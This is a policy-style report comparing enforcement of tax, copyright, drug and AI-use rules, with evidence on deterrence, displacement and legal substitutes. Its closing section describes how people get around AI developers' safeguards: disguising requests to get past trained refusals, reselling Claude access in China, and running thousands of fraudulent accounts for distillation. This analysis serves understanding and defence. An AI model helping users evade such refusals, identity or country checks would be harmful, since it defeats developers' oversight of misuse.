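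Even accurate third-party reports can shift cheating to another part of the tax return. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) describes what happened when Ecuador's tax authority told firms that other parties' records showed more revenue than the firms had declared. Many corrected the figure, often to almost exactly the amount the authority had mentioned. But for each additional dollar of revenue, they also declared 96 cents of additional costs, which nobody else reported, so the state gained very little tax. American businesses did something similar after card companies began reporting their receipts to the IRS in 2011. *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) reports that the firms most affected declared up to 24% more in receipts but offset most of the increase with higher expenses.

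Reporting also costs the reporters money, and they can vote and lobby against it. In 2021 Congress ordered payment platforms such as PayPal to report anyone who received more than $600 a year for goods or services. The old rule had applied only above $20,000 and 200 transactions. The platforms objected, and so did people who feared getting a tax form for selling used furniture. The IRS postponed the change several times, and in 2025 Congress restored the old thresholds before the new one had taken effect. A large employer that already keeps a payroll can report wages at almost no extra cost. Resistance is greater when a law requires records that the reporter would not otherwise keep, or reports about millions of people who owe little or nothing.

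### Possible third parties for AI rules

Tax compliance is high where someone other than the taxpayer supplies the information. An AI rule is more likely to work without goodwill if it can also rely on third-party reports. The reporter should already hold the information for its own purposes and should risk more by lying than it would gain by protecting a customer. The authority must be able to match each report to a particular person or company, and follow up when the report differs from what that person or company declared. The report must also cover whatever the rule is meant to control, or people will misreport what it leaves out, as the Ecuadorian firms did with their costs.

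Several kinds of business could act as third-party reporters for AI, as employers and banks do for tax. Cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and chip sellers know who bought their hardware. Outside auditors could report what they find when they examine a developer's models and records. It is harder to think of anyone who could report on an office worker using a chatbot on a personal phone. The chatbot's provider has a record of the conversation but usually doesn't know who employs the user or what the employer has forbidden.

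## Copyright enforcement and legal alternatives

People who swapped music files in the early 2000s were in much the same position as office workers who use chatbots on their personal phones. Copying was useful, private and almost free, millions of people did it, and no employer or bank reported them. Record companies, film studios and governments have since tried several remedies. Most of these remedies moved some people to legal sellers, but the effects were modest, and in Sweden they faded within months. Cheap legal streaming contributed more to the long decline of music piracy than the law did, although the law helped more than its critics usually admit.

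### Lawsuits against individual users

On 8 September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the big US record labels, sued 261 people for sharing songs. Within five years the industry had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000, according to *RIAA v. The People* (2008) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the campaign. IP-Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008) reports that defendants usually settled, often for more than $5,000, because a lawyer would have cost more. A jury ordered one Minnesota woman to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 tracks, though the judge later set the verdict aside.

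The suits seemed to have an immediate effect. In spring 2003, 29% of American internet users told the Pew Internet & American Life Project that they downloaded music. By the end of the year, only 14% did, or about 18 million people, according to *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads* (Mark, 2004). Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004) reports that a fifth of those who still downloaded music said they did so less often because of the suits. Some people probably lied to the pollster after months of headlines about lawsuits, but the measurement firm comScore also recorded declines, so lying does not explain the whole drop.

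The actual legal risk to file-sharers was very small. If 18 million people kept downloading and the industry took action against 30,000 of them over five years, each had about a 1 in 600 chance of being targeted. At $5,000 a settlement, the expected penalty over that period was about $8, less than the price of a CD. Heavy sharers faced a higher risk. Still, many people must have overestimated the danger, as taxpayers do with audits, or learned from the news that file-sharing was illegal.

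The fear was also limited to music, because users knew the labels were not suing over films or software and carried on swapping those. Even for music, the effect slowly wore off. Some of the people the RIAA sued had died or had no internet access at the time of the alleged sharing. Its investigators could trace a file to an internet connection, but not to the person using it. The RIAA gave up mass lawsuits at the end of 2008.

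### Sweden's 2009 law

Sweden tried to raise the chance of detecting copyright infringement. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) explains that from 1 April 2009, a law known as IPRED let rights holders request the personal details of suspected infringers. This made internet providers third-party reporters, but only when rights holders requested the details.

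*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compares the change in Sweden after its copyright enforcement law took effect with the change over the same period in Norway and Finland, which had no such reform. In its first six months, the law cut internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36%. File-sharing itself presumably fell by more than 16%, but it could not be measured separately from other traffic. Spotify, which had opened in Sweden the previous October, could explain some of the shift, although it had also opened in Norway and Finland.

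After six months the effects had almost disappeared, which Adermon and Liang attributed to weak enforcement. Swedes had reacted to the risk they expected. When few heard of anyone being taken to court, they went back to their old habits, even though the law had not changed.

### France's warning system

A 2009 French law set up an agency, HADOPI, to send warnings to people whose internet connections had been used for piracy. Someone who ignored two warnings could face a penalty, originally including the loss of their connection. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues used sales figures from the four major record labels to compare iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries. French sales rose by 22% to 25% more than the comparison predicted. They attribute this to public awareness of the law, which spread before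 the agency sent its first warnings in 2010.

Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report* offers a different explanation, that French sales of the iPhone, which came with iTunes, grew at the same time. This could account for part of the increase, but sales rose more in the genres people pirated most, and it is not obvious why new iPhone owners would have favoured those. Danaher and colleagues disclosed in their 2012 working paper that the international record industry federation paid Danaher to present the results and write a plain-language version, though they say they did the research independently.

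The industry has also used the study to claim more than it showed. In a later blog post, Danaher, Smith and Telang complained that people had stretched their findings. The three had tested whether the law raised iTunes sales, not whether it was good policy.

### Closing one site or blocking many

In January 2012 the US government shut down Megaupload, one of the largest sites for storing and sharing pirated films. The site closed in every country on the same day, but some countries had used it much more than others. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, found that digital film sales rose most where Megaupload had been most popular, as would be expected if the closure pushed people towards legal films. They estimated that the closure raised three studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals by 6.5% to 8.5%.

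Cinemas did not gain in the same way. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, by Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, examines ticket sales after the same closure. An early version covered 1,344 films in 49 countries. Tom's Hardware reports that blockbusters shown on more than 500 screens seemed to benefit, while takings for films overall fell slightly, though in some calculations the fall was too small to rule out chance. One possible reason for the fall is that people who watch a small film illegally tell others about it.

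British courts preferred to order internet providers to block pirate sites. Because the blocks came in waves, *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019) could compare a block on one site with blocks on many. When providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users visited other pirate sites more and turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), but they did not use legal services more. When providers blocked 53 video sites in 2014, the affected users pirated less and used legal subscription sites 7% to 12% more.

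The economists explain the difference by the effort of finding a replacement. After the single block in 2012, users only had to try the next site on the list, but after the 53 blocks in 2014, they had to search for unfamiliar sites, work out which were safe and perhaps learn to use a VPN. Some people would rather pay than do all that. The 2014 blocks worked by making piracy less convenient, though still possible for everyone. An employer's block on ChatGPT alone resembles the 2012 block, because employees can easily switch to dozens of other chatbots.

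### Internet providers' liability after *Cox v. Sony*

Rights holders turned to intermediaries because there were too many users to sue. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) that pursuing each infringer "does little to stem the tide". A few large companies connect almost everyone to the internet, so they seem to be a point where infringement could be controlled.

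American law had made such companies partly responsible for some time. In 1984 the Supreme Court protected the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people could use the machine for plenty of legal recording. In 1998 Congress gave internet providers a "safe harbour", a defence against lawsuits over their customers' copying, if they had a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which had promoted its file-sharing software as a way to copy music and films.

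Sony and other record labels sued Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, for not doing enough to stop illegal copying. The labels had hired a company called MarkMonitor to trace the copying to particular connections, and it sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. According to Sony, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

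On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox. Under the majority's rule, a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. To prove intent, a rights holder must show either that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial legal use. Continuing to serve a customer whom the provider knows to be a persistent pirate is not enough.

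Two of the nine justices agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's reasoning. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for them that providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", whatever they know about their customers, and so have little reason to keep the policies that the safe harbour rewards. The economics support her argument, since a provider that disconnects a pirate loses a subscription, and the threat of a billion-dollar verdict was the main reason to accept that loss. By contrast, an employer loses much less by reporting wages truthfully to the tax authority.

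The ruling soon affected other cases. In April the court threw out a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas provider, according to Mondaq's *ISPs Off the Hook*. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) predicted that the ruling would weaken a suit seeking up to $2.6 billion from Verizon. Users remain liable, for up to $150,000 a work if they infringe wilfully. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that the decision makes it harder to sue AI companies when their users generate infringing material. The decision does not excuse copying that a company does itself.

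Court-ordered blocking does not depend on intent, because a provider must obey an order whether or not it did anything wrong. Two bills introduced in Congress in September 2026 would bring it to the United States. Van der Sar, in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*, reports that one would let courts order both VPNs and internet providers to block foreign pirate sites, while the other, the DEFEND IP Act, expressly excludes VPNs. The difference matters because users can get around blocks with VPNs, as British users did in 2012. EFF opposes the DEFEND IP Act, and Trendacosta (2026), in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name*, argues that blocking will not protect copyright.

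### Streaming as a legal substitute

Spotify's free, advertising-funded version offered most of the music a pirate could want, without the search or the risk of a virus. This made b, the gain from breaking the rule in the deterrence formula, very small.

It is hard to show that legal streaming reduced piracy, because a hit song gets more streams, sales and illegal downloads than an obscure one. Comparing songs therefore makes streaming look as if it encourages piracy. To avoid this problem, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, used totals for each of 21 countries to examine how sales and downloads through torrents, a common method of file-sharing, changed with Spotify use in 2012 and 2013. They found that piracy fell as Spotify use rose.

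Legal sales fell too. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that 137 additional streams replaced one purchase of a track. The industry earned about $0.007 a stream, or 96 cents for 137 streams, compared with 82 cents from a sale. At least in those years, streaming reduced piracy but left the industry's revenue roughly unchanged. Other changes as Spotify grew could explain part of the result, and Waldfogel had worked as a consultant to Pandora, another streaming company. But later figures for music piracy are consistent with the result.

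### Whether piracy has risen again

Many viewers complain that the films and series they want are now spread over half a dozen subscriptions, each more expensive than before. The police agency Europol has named this fragmentation as a cause of piracy, according to TorrentFreak's *Europol Predicts Drop in Online Piracy*. The best European figures come from the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which counts visits to pirate sites. Its last full study (Bornas Cayuela, Djail and Wajsman, 2024) found that piracy grew until the end of 2021 and then levelled off, at 10.2 visits a month per internet user in 2023. The figure fell to 9.2 in 2024, according to *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, which Bornas Cayuela (2026) presented at a conference in April.

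MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) gives worldwide totals for 2025. MUSO, an anti-piracy company, also supplies the EUIPO's data, so the two sources are not independent.

| Type of content | Visits in 2024 (billions) | Visits in 2025 (billions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 96.8 | 83.4 | −13.8% |
| Publishing, mostly manga | 66.4 | 65.8 | −0.9% |
| Film | 24.3 | 16.8 | −30.9% |
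| Software | 14.9 | 11.2 | −24.5% |
| Music | 14.0 | 8.4 | −40.3% |
| All | 216.3 | 185.6 | −14.2% |

MUSO argues that piracy falls where legal services are good. Music fits this explanation well, since one subscription covers nearly everything. So does manga, where fans' translations of Japanese comics often appear before the official ones. Film is a less clear case, because the Hollywood strikes of 2023 left fewer big releases to pirate. Live sport's share of TV piracy grew from 10.3% to 11.6%, and MUSO describes it as the fastest-growing part. But TV piracy as a whole shrank, so visits for live sport fell slightly, from about 9.9 billion to 9.7 billion.

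These figures leave out illegal IPTV, which delivers hundreds of channels through an app or a box for a small subscription. Visits to sites where people sign up for it rose by 10% in the EU in 2023 (EUIPO, 2024), but nobody has good data on how many people watch. If viewers are moving from free pirate sites to IPTV, piracy has fallen by less than the table shows. Piracy Monitor also cautions that MUSO's downward trend seems to contradict much of the other data (*MUSO says 2024 piracy was down somewhat from 2023, except for publishing*). On present evidence, website piracy rose in 2021 and has since fallen, but the overall trend in piracy is unknown.

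### Convenience and the law together

Piracy still attracts 185.6 billion visits a year, so neither the law nor convenient legal services have defeated it, though people often credit convenience with doing so. The Swedish law was short-lived and the RIAA abandoned its campaign, but four of the legal measures described above raised legal sales or subscriptions by amounts that economists could detect.

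In each of those four cases, people had a legal alternative. A viewer might value a free pirate site at $15 a month and a legal subscription at $20. If the subscription costs $10, the viewer gains $10 a month from subscribing and $15 from pirating, so piracy is the better deal. A block that adds $6 worth of trouble reduces the gain from piracy to $9, and the viewer subscribes. If no subscription were available, piracy would still be worth $9 with the block in place, and the viewer would keep pirating. The viewer therefore switches only when there is both a block and a subscription. Similarly, an employer whose staff slightly prefer a forbidden chatbot needs to make it harder to use as well as offer an approved one.

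The effect of either enforcement or legal alternatives is easy to overstate. Britain had about 32 TV piracy visits per inhabitant in 2025, almost exactly the same as the United States, which has no comparable site-blocking system. MUSO suggests that Britain's fall from fourth to ninth place for TV piracy that year reflects its site-blocking, but British courts had already been ordering blocks for more than a decade.

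### Who is harmed by a breach

Piracy has an obvious victim with money and lawyers. The labels paid MarkMonitor to look for breaches because each one might have cost them a sale, and file-sharing networks exposed users' internet addresses to anyone who looked. A breach of an AI rule may harm nobody, as when a worker pastes a public press release into a banned chatbot, and then nobody has a reason to look for it. A breach could also harm a very large number of people, if someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, but those people would not know about it until it was too late.

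How much compliance is enough depends on whether the harm builds up over many small violations or could come from a single one. A film studio's losses are the sum of many small ones, so a measure that turns one pirate in ten into a customer is worth having. An office rule on confidential data is roughly similar, since halving the number of leaks about halves the damage. But if a single user could cause a catastrophe, a rule that stopped nine out of ten would-be violators would still leave most of the danger if the tenth was the most determined.

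## Drug prohibition and control of supply

Governments that ban a drug threaten users with punishment, pursue sellers, supervise offenders and restrict the chemicals needed to make the drug. Research suggests that a ban can reduce use even when millions of people break it, and that a higher chance of arrest deters more crime than a longer sentence. Controls on ingredients have caused some of the sharpest recorded falls in drug supply, but manufacturers have usually recovered within months or a few years.

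### Drinking under Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks, though drinking them was not a federal crime. Nobody kept reliable records of illegal sales, so economists have to estimate consumption from the harm heavy drinking does. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel use statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60–70%.

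It is less clear how much of that fall the ban caused. Miron and Zwiebel found that alcohol consumption was almost the same just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition. If the law had still been holding drinking down in 1933, consumption should have jumped after repeal. But the country was in the Depression, and people who had lost the habit of drinking may have taken time to regain it.

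Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, later concluded that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggested that drinkers may have cared little about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that bootleggers evaded the law so cheaply that prices barely rose. Dills and Miron (2004), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found a clearer benefit. They estimated that national Prohibition cut deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease caused by heavy drinking, by 10–20%, while earlier state bans had done very little. People in a dry state could often get alcohol from a neighbouring one.

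Opponents of Prohibition cite similar figures as proof that it failed. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* reports an estimate that Americans bought about 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14, and calls the decrease "not very significant". Whether a ban that achieves a 20% decrease has failed depends on its aims and on the harm and expense it caused. The decrease is about the same size as the reduction in AI-written text under ICML's ban on AI in peer review.

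### Cannabis after legalisation

If a ban reduces use, lifting it should increase use. *Impacts of Recreational Cannabis Legalization on Cannabis Use* (2023), a study of American twins by Stephanie Zellers and colleagues, found that twins living in states where recreational cannabis was legal used it about 20% more often than their co-twins in states where it was not. Because twins share a family background, differences in upbringing are unlikely to explain the gap.

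Teenagers seem to have reacted differently. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2021) analysed surveys of American high-school students from 1993 to 2019 and found no sign that legalisation had increased their cannabis use. The ban still applies to teenagers, since shops may not sell cannabis to them.

Researchers disagree about how much of the growth in adult cannabis use legalisation caused. Use was already rising before the first recreational shops opened in 2014, and people may admit to it more readily once it is legal. Legalisation also brings advertising and lower prices, so the increase that follows does not show how much use the penalties alone had prevented.

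### Certainty and severity of punishment

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the research on crime and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. This research does not support the simplified deterrence formula, which gives equal weight to the chance of punishment and its severity.

Longer sentences had little effect in most of the studies Nagin finds convincing. In Florida, offending barely fell when people turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. The law reduced their arrests by about 20%, probably at a cost far above the benefit. Nagin attributes the weak effects to diminishing returns, since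 adding years to an already long sentence deters few additional people. People who are arrested can also lose a job or their family's respect, whatever sentence a court imposes.

By contrast, more police on the street reliably reduced crime. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime cut calls to the police by 6% to 13%. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Unapproved AI use is like fraud in that someone walking past a desk is unlikely to notice it.

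Nagin limits the claim that certainty of punishment deters more than severity to the chance of being caught, because nearly all the evidence concerns that chance rather than the chance of prison after an arrest. Being caught must also have some unpleasant consequence. In one experiment, people paid overdue fines when they faced a short, imminent jail term.

### Hawaii's HOPE experiment and its repetition

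In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, began applying these ideas to people on probation, many of whom used methamphetamine. Probation officers had tested them for drugs too rarely, and courts had tended to respond to violations late or not at all, and then to send someone to prison for months or years. Under Alm's programme, HOPE, a judge first warned each person in open court. Officers then tested them at random, and every failed test or missed appointment led to immediate arrest and usually a few days in jail.

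*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports a trial that randomly assigned 330 people to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. Over a year, people on HOPE failed an average of 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% for those on ordinary probation, and were much less likely to be arrested for a new offence. Jail terms varied in length between judges, but the length made no difference to how often people broke the rules again.

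Dozens of similar programmes followed. The US Justice Department then paid for a larger trial, with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports much less encouraging results.

| Outcome | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary probation | Four sites, HOPE | Four sites, ordinary probation |
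|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments (Hawaii: average share of appointments; four sites: share of people) | 9% | 23% | 30% | 44% |
| Arrested again | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |

In the four-site trial, the differences in arrests and revocations were too small to rule out chance. Poor execution is unlikely to explain this, because *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* rated the programmes' implementation very good to excellent. A separate trial in Delaware gave similar results. The paper suggests that HOPE's advantage depends on how local courts already run probation, with less to improve where they respond to breaches fairly promptly.

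Even in the four-site trial, people on HOPE kept more appointments and were more likely to pay their fines, and there were signs that they used fewer drugs. Probation officers could check all of this directly. Frequent checks with mild penalties therefore seem to improve the behaviour being checked, but they do not reliably make people more law-abiding in general.

### Controls on methamphetamine ingredients

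A government can restrict a drug's precursors, the chemicals it is made from, instead of watching users. Most American methamphetamine was once made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Only nine factories in the world produced these chemicals, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, so the factories were an obvious place to control supply.

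US law restricted the sources of these chemicals one at a time. A 1989 law made wholesalers keep records of their sales of the chemicals, but it exempted medicines. Illegal drug makers could still use pills that contained only ephedrine until a 1995 law covered those, and a 1997 rule covered pseudoephedrine products. Each change had measurable effects because it covered a source that large illegal manufacturers were using.

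The sharpest fall in supply came in 1995, when the government acted against suppliers of the ingredients for methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines halved, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions had nearly recovered to their old levels within eighteen months. Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and doubted that it would be easy to repeat with other drugs (quoted in Shostack, *It's hard to change a market*).

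James Cunningham and colleagues studied many such controls over two decades, including controls on chemicals used to process cocaine and heroin. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, combines these studies with other researchers' work. Of the 37 measures in the review, 14 worked. The 23 that failed mostly targeted chemicals that few manufacturers used, affected only small producers, or were easy for suppliers to get around. The table gives some of the review's results, along with Dobkin and Nicosia's results for 1995.

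| Control | Drug | Change | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wholesale rules, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| US wholesale rules, 1989 | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1 to 2 years |
| US action against suppliers, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Price tripled, purity down from 90% to 20% | 4 months for price, about 18 for purity |
| US rules on pseudoephedrine products, 1997 | Methamphetamine | Voluntary treatment admissions in California down 31% | 4 years |
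| US rules on sodium permanganate, 2006 | Cocaine | Price doubled, past-year use down 32% | Little recovery after 5 to 8 years |
| US federal limits on shop sales, 2006 | Methamphetamine | No change in the number of illegal laboratories seized | – |

The score of 14 out of 37 is only a rough guide. The review counts the 1995 law and the closure of a rogue supplier that year as separate successes, although both probably reflect the same collapse in purity. In seven of its 26 studies, according to the review, other events could easily have affected the results.

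Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, admires Cunningham's work but complains that it neglects other explanations for sudden changes in drug markets. The cocaine result for 2006 needs particular caution because the rule on sodium permanganate took effect that December, the same month Mexico sent its army against the drug cartels. Some other results are puzzling. The purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by 16 and 14 percentage points after two Canadian rules in 2003, and fell by 14 after a third in 2004.

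### Displacement to other places and methods

Displacement happens when enforcement moves a forbidden activity instead of ending it. Researchers have measured it well for methamphetamine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that state limits on sales of cold medicines cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36%, but it found no evidence that people used less of the drug. Imports from Mexico filled much of the gap.

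A later study by Freylejer and Orr, summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, found that prices did rise, by 40% to 55% in the areas farthest from the Mexican border. Imports' share of the market there grew from about 40% to between 60% and 75%. Freylejer and Orr estimate that this switch to imports cancelled 62% to 83% of the effect on prices. Without it, a 40% increase would have been between 105% and 235%.

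Mexico's restrictions on imports of the two ingredients in 2008 and 2009 moved some production back to the United States, where small laboratories became more active again, according to Scott Cunningham, Keith Finlay and Charles Stoecker. Some of these laboratories used a crude method that needs only a plastic bottle and a small quantity of pills.

Large Mexican producers replaced ephedrine with a chemical called P2P, which yields an equal mixture of a potent and a much weaker form of methamphetamine. Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues found in *Mexico's precursor chemical controls* that weaker types became more common in the United States as a result. But manufacturers learned to isolate the potent form. By 2010 most methamphetamine in the United States came from P2P, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*. The DEA's *CY 2023 Methamphetamine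 Annual Report* (2025) gives an average purity of 95.5% for the seized samples it analysed in detail, higher than before the 1995 disruption.

Fentanyl producers adapted in a similar way. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* describes how Asian suppliers began selling the ingredients to producers in Mexico when China restricted the whole class of fentanyl drugs in 2019. International rules then banned the two main ingredients, and suppliers switched to others. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) finds that the chemical suppliers are still few and concentrated, mostly in China. Having few suppliers is not enough for lasting control if they can keep changing the product.

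Displacement is not inevitable, however. Nagin reports that extra patrols at high-crime places did not push much crime into the surrounding streets, and sometimes reduced it there too. A thief who sees a police officer may go home, whereas a drug manufacturer who loses a supplier still has paying customers and a strong reason to find another supplier.

### Selective enforcement and respect for the law

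When millions of people break a ban, the police can punish only a few of them, and may choose them unfairly. The American Civil Liberties Union's *A Tale of Two Countries* (2020) found that Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana in 2018, although the two groups used it at similar rates. The cause of the disparity is still disputed, but prejudice or heavier policing of some neighbourhoods could explain it.

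Critics of Prohibition, including Albert Einstein in 1921, also argued that unenforceable laws destroy respect for government. This fits Tyler's finding that people obey authorities they consider legitimate. But the claim rests mostly on argument, because so much else changed in the 1920s that it is hard to isolate Prohibition's effect on Americans' respect for other laws.

### How much time a control buys

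A ban that many people break can still make the banned product more expensive and harder to find, which leads some people to use less of it and others to start later. Under Prohibition, bootleggers took several years to bring drinking back to two-thirds of its earlier level. Such a delay helps most when the authorities can use the time to prepare.

Controls on drug ingredients have held back supply for anywhere from four months to several years, and much of the difference came from how quickly producers found substitutes. Methamphetamine producers could switch to another supplier or country, and eventually to another chemical. Export controls on AI chips also restrict an ingredient, so the delay they cause depends on how soon a developer can smuggle chips, buy them elsewhere or manage with fewer.

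## Rules on who may use a model and for what

A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can enforce its rules more easily than a record label or a drug agency can, because every user has to send requests to it. It can check who is asking, log the requests and refuse to answer. Even so, developers struggle to keep out determined users, and they have little leverage over a customer more powerful than they are. If they publish the model's weights (its trained parameters), they lose nearly all of this control.

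### Five layers of control

Developers govern use through terms of service, identity checks, country restrictions, monitoring and refusals trained into the model. Terms of service on their own depend on users' goodwill, since anyone can accept them and then ignore them. The other measures make a breach harder or riskier.

| Layer | What a user who ignores the rule faces | Needs goodwill? | Once the weights are public |
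|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Nothing, unless another layer exposes the breach | Yes | A licence may still apply |
| Account and identity checks | The trouble of finding a false or borrowed identity | No | No account to check |
| Country restrictions | The cost of an intermediary | Only if the developer takes the user's word for the location | No effect |
| Monitoring and suspension | Loss of the account, if the developer notices | No | No record for the developer to read |
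| Trained refusals | A model that declines the request | No | Others can train them out |

Trained refusals can work even when users don't intend to follow the rules and their identity is unknown. But a model cannot verify a user's claim to be a security researcher, and users sometimes get past a refusal by disguising the request. Monitoring can catch misuse that refusals miss, because it can reveal patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which looks harmless until variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

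### Resold access to Claude in China

Many developers restrict their products by country. OpenAI's list of supported places omits at least 40 countries and territories, according to Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026). Anthropic does not offer its model Claude in China. Its latest policy, in force since 12 November 2026, also excludes overseas companies controlled from unsupported regions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports. Restrictions on ChatGPT in 2023 had no visible effect on scientists' use of it, but Anthropic now enforces its rules much more aggressively.

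People in China still get access to Claude through intermediaries. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes a rapidly growing resale trade. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Large companies, including ByteDance and Ant Group, have reportedly found indirect routes too (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

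Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of the bans (Yuan, 2026). Citing the company's share prospectus, Yuan also reports that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers whom Anthropic later found to have broken its rules. That is $1.65 billion to $2.3 billion, out of about $33 billion. Yuan assumes that much of this money came from Chinese users, but the figure covers all kinds of breaches and excludes revenue from customers Anthropic never caught.

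The developer therefore earns money from rule-breakers until it bans them, much as an internet provider earns subscription fees from pirates. Anthropic has a commercial reason to ban some of them anyway, because rivals can train their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

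Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls against China, so it is hardly neutral. But OpenAI gave a similar account to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security.

Suspending accounts deters few people if replacements are cheap. Suppose a programmer in Shanghai would pay $200 a month more for Claude than for the best Chinese model, loses an account every month and pays $30 for the next one. The programmer still gains $170 a month, even though detection is certain. Suspensions would deter the programmer only if Anthropic made replacements much more expensive or Chinese developers closed the gap in quality. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) quotes a researcher, Zilan Qian, who puts Chinese models six to nine months behind American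 ones. WIRED also found engineers who preferred Claude for writing code.

Stricter checks can shut out people who have broken no rule. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that Claude users complained in October 2026 that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they proved their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which adds that Anthropic has not confirmed nationality as the reason. Under the November policy, access depends on location and company ownership, so a Russian living in New Zealand should qualify.

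Nobody outside the company knows how common such mistakes are. Yuan reports that about 42,000 of 398,000 appeals in the first half of the year succeeded, which is roughly 11% of appeals but under 0.4% of bans. Many banned accounts probably belonged to fraudsters who didn't appeal, though some honest users may not have appealed either.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department has far more leverage over Anthropic than a programmer who loses an account does. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and in early 2026 the department wanted Anthropic to relax them. *Comprehension Decay Went Live This Week* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a February Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era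 law for compelling industry, unless the company agreed by the 27th.

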